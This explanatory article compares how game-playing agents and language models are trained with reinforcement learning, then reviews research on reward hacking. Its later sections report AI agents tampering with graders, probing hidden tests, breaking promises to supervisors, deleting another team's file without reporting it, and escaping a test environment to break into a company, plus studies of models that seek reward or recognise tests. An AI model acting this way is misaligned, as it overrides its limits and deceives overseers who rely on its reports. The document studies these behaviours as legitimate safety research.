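# Which training methods of game-playing agents language models have adopted, and which they still lack

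## How game agents were trained, and how to tell whether language models are trained the same way

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Its best-known successes came in games. A backgammon program nearly matched the best human players in the early 1990s, and between 2016 and 2019 other programs defeated champions at Go and at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Developers first trained large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, to imitate human text. They have since added reinforcement learning, including several methods from the game programs. Some of those programs surpassed human players, so it is useful to know how many of their training methods language models now share.

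### Reinforcement learning with four counters

In a simple game, two players start with a pile of four counters and take turns removing one or two. Whoever removes the last counter wins. A program that plays this game needs a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each position. Before training, "take one" and "take two" each have a probability of one half.

The agent computes those probabilities from numbers called weights. A large game agent's neural network has more than a hundred million weights, but one for each position is enough for this game. The full pile has weight w, and the agent takes one counter from it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), which is one half when w = 0. Raising w makes the agent more likely to take one counter and less likely to take two.

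The program now plays both sides. The first player takes two counters, and the second player takes the remaining two and wins. A complete attempt, from the start to the final score, is called a rollout. The final score is the reward, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. There is no reward before the end. Then, for each action in the rollout, training multiplies together a small step size, the reward, and the slope of the logarithm of that action's probability with respect to the weight, and adds the product to the weight. The first player took two and lost, and at w = 0 the slope for that action is −0.5. With a step size of 0.4, w changes by 0.4 × (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.2, and the probability of taking one from the full pile rises from 50% to about 55%.

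That happens to be the right direction, but one game is poor evidence. While both sides still move at random, a player who opens by taking one counter wins three quarters of the time, and one who opens by taking two wins half the time. Three games in eight therefore push w the wrong way, and only the average update over many games reliably pushes it towards taking one.

It is also hard to tell which move within a single game caused a loss. If the first player opens well by taking one but later loses by taking one from a pile of two, both moves receive the same reward of −1. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) calls working out how much each earlier action contributed to a late result the "temporal credit assignment" problem. The article also contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the correct output for every input. In the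 counter game, nobody tells the program which move was correct.

In self-play, the opponent is a copy or version of the learner, so it improves as the learner does, unlike a fixed opponent. As training improves the policy for a pile of two, the opponent takes both counters there more often, and opening with two goes from winning half the time to losing every time. The stronger opponent therefore gives a clearer signal about the opening move. Eventually the policy opens with one and wins every game in which it moves first. No better policy exists, so more training brings no further improvement.

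### Five agents that learned to play

TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Tesauro wrote, is a neural network that estimates the likely result from any position. To move, it scored every legal move and chose the one with the best estimate. It learned from games against itself, beginning with random weights, when a game could run to several thousand moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Tesauro attacked credit assignment with a method called temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate by means of the next one:

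Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, with k running from 1 to t

Yₜ is the network's estimate at move t, α is the step size, ∇Yₖ is the direction in weight space that raises the estimate at move k, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back in the game a correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. Over many games, information about who won therefore spreads from the estimates for the last moves back to those for the first.

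A version with no knowledge of good play, trained for 200,000 games, reached what Tesauro calls a strong intermediate level. This equalled Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games. Later versions added hand-made descriptions of features that experts consider important, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Experts changed how they play some opening rolls after studying the program's choices.

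AlphaGo, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, recounts that AlphaGo's developers first trained a policy network on human games. They then used that network to guide a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before each move. The rest of AlphaGo's training came from self-play.

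DeepMind then removed the human games, first in AlphaGo Zero and then in AlphaZero, which applied one method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules and nothing else about how to play. Its network has two outputs for each position: p, a list of move probabilities, and v, a forecast of the result. A tree search uses both to pick moves. After each game training reduces the quantity

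(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, π is the list of move probabilities that the search arrived at, and the last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. In words, the forecast moves towards what happened, and the quick judgement p moves towards what the slower search preferred. Chess took nine hours of training. In matches of 100 games AlphaZero lost none to Stockfish, then a leading chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion at shogi. The generality had a limit, though. The same procedure had to produce a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

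OpenAI Five applied self-play to Dota 2, a much longer game than chess or Go, in which each team sees only part of the map. A game involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Five copies of one network, which had about 159 million weights, each controlled one hero. Wins were too rare to serve as the only training signal, so the reward also covered events such as deaths and the collection of resources, which the researchers weighted using their knowledge of the game. Hand-written scripts handled some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items, and the agent played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. On 13 April 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none.

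AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, returned to human data, first learning to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. This alone placed it above 84% of ranked humans. DeepMind then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the match result as the main reward, with extra reward for following strategies sampled from human games and a penalty for drifting away from the imitation policy. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of players. Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much the human data contributed in a smaller experiment. On a rating scale where a bot that never acts scores 0, an agent trained without any human data scored 149, and one trained with the full method scored 1,540.

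The table compares the designs. A dash means none of the papers named above gives the figure. OpenAI published the total of 45,000 years for OpenAI Five after the match. A TPU is a Google chip built for neural networks, and a ply is one move by one side.

| Agent | Human games | Source of reward | Amount of play in training | Hardware for training | Search | Opponents in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
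| TD-Gammon | None; expert features from version 1.0 | Result, with double wins counted separately | 200,000 games for the version without expert features | — | Two-ply from version 2.0 | Itself |
| AlphaGo | Yes, to start the policy | Win or loss | OpenAI Five trained 25 times as long | — | Tree search | Itself |
| AlphaZero | None | Win, draw or loss | 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi, 21 million of Go | 5,000 TPUs to play, 64 newer TPUs to update weights | Tree search, 800 simulations per move in training | Its latest version |
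| OpenAI Five | None | Result plus hand-chosen events | About 45,000 years over 10 months | 80,000 to 172,800 CPUs; 480 to 1,536 GPUs to update weights and 500 to 1,440 to choose actions | None in play; a look-ahead program picked heroes | Its latest version in 80% of games, older versions in 20% |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 recorded games | Result plus reward for following human strategies | 44 days, with 16,000 matches at once for each of 12 agents | 32 TPUs for each agent | None | A league of almost 900 saved and current versions |

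The five agents in the table were trained in quite different ways, which matters when asking whether language models are "trained like AlphaZero". Two of the agents started from human games, and the two that played the most complicated games did not use search during play. OpenAI Five did not learn from human games, as The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported of an early version, but human judgement still shaped it through its reward and scripts. All five had a reward that could be determined from the game's rules, practised against versions of themselves, and played far more than a human could in a lifetime.

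They also each needed some source of variety. A deterministic program that always plays its highest-rated move against itself may see only a small range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works in those positions. Tesauro thought the dice were one reason his backgammon program avoided this. AlphaZero's developers added random noise to its move probabilities, OpenAI randomised the heroes and items in each training game, and AlphaStar drew on human strategies that it would have been very unlikely to discover alone.

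### How developers make a language model

Developers today train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous body of text, assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly, but training has not yet rewarded it for solving problems. Developers usually follow pretraining with a shorter round of imitation on examples of good answers. The second main stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a software fault. An automatic check or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. The terms from the counter game apply almost unchanged.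 The model is the policy, an action is the next token or a larger step such as running a command, and a rollout is a whole answer or working session. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs (2025)*, a survey of research on language models that act in changing environments, formalises the subject with Markov decision processes, the same mathematics of states, actions and rewards that researchers use for games.

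AlphaStar was trained in roughly the same order, with imitation first and reinforcement learning second. Starting from human text therefore sets language models apart from AlphaZero, but not from game agents as a group. A larger difference is breadth. AlphaZero needed a new network for each board game, whereas developers expect one language model to handle law, arithmetic and small talk with the same weights. The drawback of this breadth is that a helpful answer often has no agreed score, whereas a game of chess does.

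### The game agents did not learn while they competed

These agents did their learning before their famous matches and did not pick up an opponent's habits from one game to the next. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists TD-Gammon, AlphaGo and OpenAI Five among the systems whose developers trained them beforehand and then held them fixed. According to the original papers on the other two agents, Silver and colleagues tested fully trained copies of AlphaZero, and DeepMind entered snapshots of AlphaStar from three points in its training on the game's public matchmaking service.

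OpenAI Five did not learn from its win over OG, although its training run continued until 22 April 2019, nine days after the match. The data for that run came from self-play, and the run was the same one that OpenAI had kept going through ten months of changes to the game and the network.

The agents could still respond to an opponent within a game. AlphaStar's policy takes in every observation since the game began, so an enemy move in the second minute can affect the policy's choice in the eighth, even though its weights stay the same. In-context learning is similar, in that text in the context improves a language model's performance without changing its weights.

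Freezing the agents after training did little harm. Behdin and colleagues say this is because the environments either stayed the same or were easy to simulate accurately, or because the agents were used too briefly or in too confined a setting for the world to drift far from the training data. Go, for example, had the same rules on the day of the match as in training. Freezing a finished policy for the four counters would not make it worse, and they cite a real program of this kind, a checkers engine that has provably solved its game and so could not improve with further learning. Their paper argues that many systems in use should keep learning, so they had no motive to understate the harm of freezing.

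When the game did change, the agent's developers could make training and match conditions the same again. Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft II, changed the set of competition maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's test. DeepMind did not retrain the agent, which played only on the four maps that appeared in both sets. When Dota 2 got a new version, OpenAI switched its training to that version eight days before facing OG.

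Freezing the agents probably still had some drawbacks. After the match, OpenAI opened its agent to the public for four days. Berner and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 3,140 of its 7,215 wins were abandoned games, which they count as wins. Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 defeats, so at least one team beat it more than once, and a frozen agent could not learn to fix whatever weakness that team had found. AlphaStar played under an anonymous account, and Vinyals and colleagues state that their conditions do not directly measure how far people could exploit it in repeated play. The evidence that freezing did little harm comes from short exposure, mostly to opponents who had little time to study the agent.

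Games therefore made learning during deployment unnecessary, so the game agents had no such ability for language models to copy. A language model, however, may work for months inside one company, on systems that were not in its training and that change every week. If it has to keep learning there, its developers cannot borrow a finished method from AlphaZero or OpenAI Five, whose designers never had to solve that problem.

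### Grades of adoption, and two kinds of gap

In this comparison, a trait is one identifiable part of how a system learns, such as automatic scoring or practice against versions of itself. A trait counts as *adopted* if developers use it to train the models they ship. It counts as *adopted in altered form* if they train those models with something that serves the same purpose but has a clearly different design. For example, AlphaStar used an altered form of AlphaZero's self-play. Its agents also practised against versions of themselves, but a matchmaking procedure picked their opponents from a large league, and some of the league's agents were there only to find weaknesses in the main agents.

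A trait is *research only* if experiments have made it work with language models but there is no evidence that a developer has used it to train a shipped model. It is *absent* if no experiment has made it work either. Companies publish their training methods selectively, so a laboratory may be privately using a method graded *research only*. A grade of *adopted* is less likely to be too high, because it requires positive evidence of use.

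A missing or incomplete trait is an engineering problem if a known method can fill the gap given more computation, environments or data, and a research problem if no known method can.

Game-playing agents faced both kinds of gap. In Dota 2, the gap was mostly one of engineering. OpenAI trained its agent with proximal policy optimization, an existing general-purpose algorithm, and Berner and colleagues say the key ingredient was scaling existing systems. They supported this by training a second agent from scratch once the code and the game version had stopped changing. The second agent took two months and about a fifth of the computation to train, and it beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. This is a very clear case of an engineering gap, because the same method worked again with less computation once the surrounding engineering was in place.

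StarCraft II looks more like a research gap that researchers closed. Plain self-play can cycle in this game, with strategy A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the agent keeps changing without improving overall. Vinyals and colleagues judged that plain self-play could not feasibly discover new strategies in StarCraft II, and they designed the league to address the cycling. In their comparison, an agent trained by plain self-play earned a high rating but was more prone to forget how to beat its own earlier versions. The comparison used one map and one pairing of the game's three races, with a cap on training steps. It doesn't rule out that plain self-play would have worked with vastly more computation. In general, it is easier to show that a known method closes a gap than to show that no known method could.

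A gap can also change from a research problem into a largely engineering one, once a method works on a small scale and keeps improving as the network and the amount of practice grow. Tesauro found this pattern in backgammon, where larger networks trained on more games played substantially better. He also warned that outside games it may not be possible to simulate the whole environment, and the nearly unlimited supply of practice would then be lost. Twenty-four years later, the OpenAI team described a similar limit. It conjectured that its methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies could run in parallel. Very little of what people ask of a language model is a contest of that kind, and much of it has no simulator. Often there is also no way to score the result, and the weight update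 needs a score.

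## Scoring attempts automatically

The rules of a board game decide who won, so AlphaZero's developers never had to build a scoring system. Developers of language models have to build one for each kind of task, and it has to run without a person because training can involve millions of attempts. They mainly use verifiable rewards, which are scores that an automatic check computes. Analysts at SemiAnalysis observed that reinforcement learning on language models worked best where such checks exist, as in coding and mathematics, and that it was difficult to improve models on tasks where the reward was hard to define.

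### Answers, tests and proofs

Answers to mathematics problems are the simplest to check. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students, as a training task. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. The model writes its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, and a short program compares it with 117. In the standard recipe, as described in Oakland University's lecture *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, over more than 100,000 problems.

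The program checks only the final answer. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0. The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51, and both include (0, 0), so the total is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A model that counts (0, 0) twice answers 118 and gets no reward for an almost perfect solution, while a model whose two mistakes cancel out gets the full reward. Answer matching also requires a problem whose answer someone already knows and a model can't easily guess, since random guesses on a yes-or-no question would be rewarded half the time.

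For code, the checking program runs what the model wrote on a set of test cases, each pairing an input with the expected output. Developers hide the tests, since a model that can read them can write a program that just returns the listed outputs. Even so, an incorrect program can pass hidden tests. If the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the inputs (3, 5) and (2, 9), a program that always returns the second number passes both. More tests would catch that program, but any set of tests covers only some of the inputs the code will receive in use.

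Of the automatic ways to score an attempt, a proof checker comes closest to the rules of a game. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, where each step must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, and the checker rejects the whole proof if one step fails. Mistakes therefore can't cancel out, and no input is left unchecked. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from rewards of this kind. However, the checker doesn't verify that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean with assumptions that contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the checker will accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. Few of the tasks people give language models can be written as formal proofs.

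### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In 2024 it was unclear whether checks this simple could teach a language model to reason, or whether it first had to imitate worked solutions by people. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make its reasoning model o1, but it had not published the recipe. In January 2025, an experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek changed many researchers' minds. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained network, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without the usual round of imitation on good answers. The company named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

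The reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. The accuracy part depended on whether the model's boxed answer to a mathematics problem matched the correct one, or whether its program compiled and passed test cases. The format part required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained, and the model received no worked human solutions to copy.

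Each training step sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. A method called GRPO then updated the model to favour attempts that scored above the average for their question. On the 2024 AIME, the average accuracy of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model's answers grew longer during training and began to include checks of earlier reasoning and alternative approaches. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages. Part of the improvement came from a change at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped.

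Like AlphaZero, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from outcomes without worked examples, but it started from a pretrained network that could already solve about one AIME problem in six. This matters because reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score the same, so the update can't favour one over another. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tests this dependence by first training a base model towards or away from the answer 117, using 128 samples to estimate how often it reaches that answer, and then comparing how reinforcement learning fares from each starting point.

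DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were also unpleasant to read. It mixed English and Chinese within one answer, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the company began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly reduced accuracy, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.

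### Rubrics and judging models

A letter of condolence or a review of the evidence on a drug has no answer key. One substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria such as "cites the original study" or "mentions the main objection". A judging model, usually another language model, marks each criterion, and the marks add up to the reward. The developer can still read what earns points, but deciding whether an answer meets a criterion now takes judgement, and the judge can make mistakes that the trained model may learn to exploit.

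*SciLENS* (2026) describes a research agent trained with a composite reward of this kind. Over 1,200 training steps, the reward rose steeply and levelled off near 80. The agent's tool calls per task started at about 48, dipped, rose, then fell again as the agent became more economical. The paper presents these results as confirmation that training led to thorough and carefully validated scientific work. The reward curve can't establish that, since an agent that had only learned to write what the judge scores highly would produce the same curve.

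A reward model gives one overall score, with no list of criteria. To build one for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers to the same question. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek dropped pairs with only a small difference in score, and it kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Shuffling the order and matching the lengths address two known biases, but any bias that nobody has thought of stays in the reward.

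DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. The final stage of training DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that this final stage was feasible only because earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

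*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) trained Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to question another model and uncover hidden misbehaviour. It tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own. One measured how concerning the findings looked, and the other was a pass-or-fail score on target models with a planted behaviour. Both failed because the auditor learned to hack them, by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established.

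### Where current models get their rewards

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with automatic scoring, using exact checks for reasoning tasks and judging models for other tasks. It released the model to the public, so the method counts as adopted. More recent reports describe similar mixtures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward with many components that target different principles, which the developers tracked across 318 training runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

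Some of the evidence about the leading closed models comes from safety research. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies snapshots from a real training run of OpenAI's o3 and states that laboratories train models extensively on coding, where unit tests give clear signals about what counts. It also cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which early snapshots speculate about what a hypothetical grader probably checks and tailor their output to it. Such reports confirm that graders of some kind shape these models, but they don't show how much of the reward comes from exact checks and how much from judging models.

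### A win is the goal, and a passed test stands in for it

AlphaZero's developers wanted a program that wins at Go, and they rewarded it for winning, however ugly or baffling the win. A developer who rewards a language model for passing tests wants code that works, and passing the tests is only evidence of that. Some game agents had a similar problem. OpenAI Five earned reward for gathering resources, a proxy for winning, although its developers could always check who won. Højmark and colleagues mention another agent that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video-game level but learned to run to the right instead.

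A checker that accepts even a small share of wrong answers can misdirect most of the reward on hard tasks, where developers most want progress. Suppose a model solves 5% of its tasks, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the model is rewarded for 50 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so only about a third of its rewards go to correct answers. The same checker would do little harm on easy tasks. If the model solved half of them, 500 of its 550 rewards would go to correct answers. For about 84% of the rewards to go to correct answers on the hard tasks, the checker could accept no more than 1% of the wrong ones.

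How much harm the 95 undeserved rewards do depends on whether they have a common cause. The *Beam Model Technical Report* borrows an idea from population genetics to estimate how fast a behaviour spreads in training:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here Δθ is the growth in the behaviour's weight on a logarithmic scale, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is their average advantage, meaning how far they score above other attempts at the same task. The developers fit the constant κη on a single run. A correct solution and an accepted wrong answer earn the same score, so they have the same advantage. If one trick, such as always returning the second number, accounts for all 95 wrong answers, its π is 0.095, against 0.05 for real solutions, and its Δθ is 1.9 times as large. If the 95 are unrelated accidents, each is too rare to spread much. A checker with one consistent flaw is therefore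 more dangerous than one that makes random errors equally often.

Beam's developers tested a related equation, in which reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores among attempts at the same task. Its predictions correlated with the actual gains across the 318 runs at 0.79, and were better than predictions based only on the model's success rate over several tries. This is good evidence about how reward grows, but weaker evidence about how any particular trick does.

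Imperfect tests can still teach a model something useful. *OpenThoughts-Agent* looked for reward hacking in its coding agent and concluded that the agent had learned legitimate exploration. Of 100 tasks outside the training set, 18 went from fail to pass and one went from pass to fail. Tests also score those tasks, but a trick specific to the training tests would probably not have transferred so well.

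### How often released models cheat

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. The scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

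The table combines rates from Gray Swan with rates from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the launch, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
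| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates vary widely, even between models from one developer, which suggests that training on automatic rewards doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating. But it is unclear from the rates what caused the cheating, and some of it, like the deleted file, has little to do with a score. A low rate can also make a model look better than it is if the model recognises tests. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer.

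Other evaluators keep finding the same behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its own agent tests and found both leaked solutions and attempts to game the grader. The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

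Cheating can also spread between agents with no further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

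### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

A model might cheat from a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped. It might also have a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research call this tendency reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

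To address this, the researchers changed what the model believes the grader wants. They generated about 9,200 fictional documents, including memos and news articles, for each of two versions of events. Half the documents described what the grader prefers, and half described what another party, such as users, prefers. In one version, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and in the other, the preferences are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version and compared how the two copies wrote code. Since the choice is purely stylistic, any difference indicates whose preference influences the model more. They didn't simply state the preferences in the prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

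They first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations.

They then applied it to four snapshots of o3 from different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was pronounced in two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed in the other two. Preferences changed comparatively little when the grader was not one of the two parties.

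Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When the documents instead said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%, respectively. The late snapshot had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the first set did not teach it to lie. The drop to 9% suggests that its honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to earn reward.

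Training models to cheat on tests strengthened their tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred style. The shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model. As further evidence, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5, a released model, has distinct internal representations of environments that are easier and harder to hack. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

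*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find it. One attempt on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that any training on verifiable rewards produces reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for when such traits should spread. It expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities, and the researchers checked it on several training pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This is plausible because variety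 limits how many rewards a narrow trick can earn. If 10,000 rewarded attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn at most 1,000 rewards. Over 1,000 environments, it can earn at most 10. Working out what the grader rewards can succeed in every environment, so it can earn up to 10,000 rewards in either case. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start.

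Game developers added variety to training to stop their agents settling on narrow strategies, which favoured the general strategy of playing well. In language models, variety might instead favour the general strategy of producing whatever the grader scores highly.

### Remedies

Some developers improve how attempts are scored. After their first two rewards failed, Rosu and Wang had a judging model compare two investigations of the same target, which proved harder to exploit than scoring each one separately. They also made half of the training targets harmless, so that inventing problems would not be rewarded. The small auditor then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. Beam's developers used their predictions to find unwanted habits early, and designed filters and reward changes to suppress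 them. The habits they name are mild, such as unnecessary formatting.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent cheats by taking one, without a human or a judging model. It also tests whether warnings in the prompt can prevent exploits that the warnings don't describe. Planted shortcuts give a reliable count, but an agent may still find a shortcut that nobody planted.

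Højmark and colleagues warn that if a developer gives no reward for the cheats it detects, a reward-seeking model may learn only that this particular grader doesn't reward this particular cheat. In earlier work, some of them found that alignment training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy. It changes the training instructions, for example by openly permitting the exploit, so that the rewarded behaviour conflicts less with them. The model is then less likely to learn to defy its developers, but unwanted behaviour can still carry over to other settings.

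OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward good conduct directly in realistic scenarios that call for traits such as truthfulness, and reported broad improvements on alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with gains that extended to subjects outside the training set, but the effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

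## Running many attempts in parallel

One scored attempt is weak evidence about which behaviour to reinforce, as the counter game showed, so developers produce very many attempts. To train game-playing agents, they ran thousands of copies of the game. Attempts by a language model are harder to mass-produce. A coding agent, for example, needs its own computer, with files to edit and programs to run, and each attempt may take minutes or hours.

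### One pass through the training loop

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. It trained the model on several groups of machines, each with a different job.

Suppose the next task is to fix a bug in a software project. The trainer, which holds the newest weights, requests several attempts. For each one, a separate service starts a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with its own copy of the project. A generator, one of the machines that run copies of the model, produces the first action, such as a command to search the project's files. The sandbox carries it out, and the output is added to the text the model uses to produce its next action. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the generators, said on Sequoia Capital's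 podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that an attempt might take about 50 such turns.

When the model finishes, the system scores the result. Cursor's reward depends on whether the code is correct, how concise it is and whether it follows good engineering practice. The trainer then compares the attempts at each task and adjusts the weights to favour the higher-scoring ones. Each of these steps took between 5 and 15 minutes for Composer 2.

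The generators then need the new weights. A full copy of the model is about a terabyte, and Cursor's generators were spread across the United States and Europe, so sending a full copy after every step would have been slow. Because one step changes the weights only slightly, Cursor sent just the differences, which compressed to a few gigabytes. The generators paused for perhaps 30 seconds to load them.

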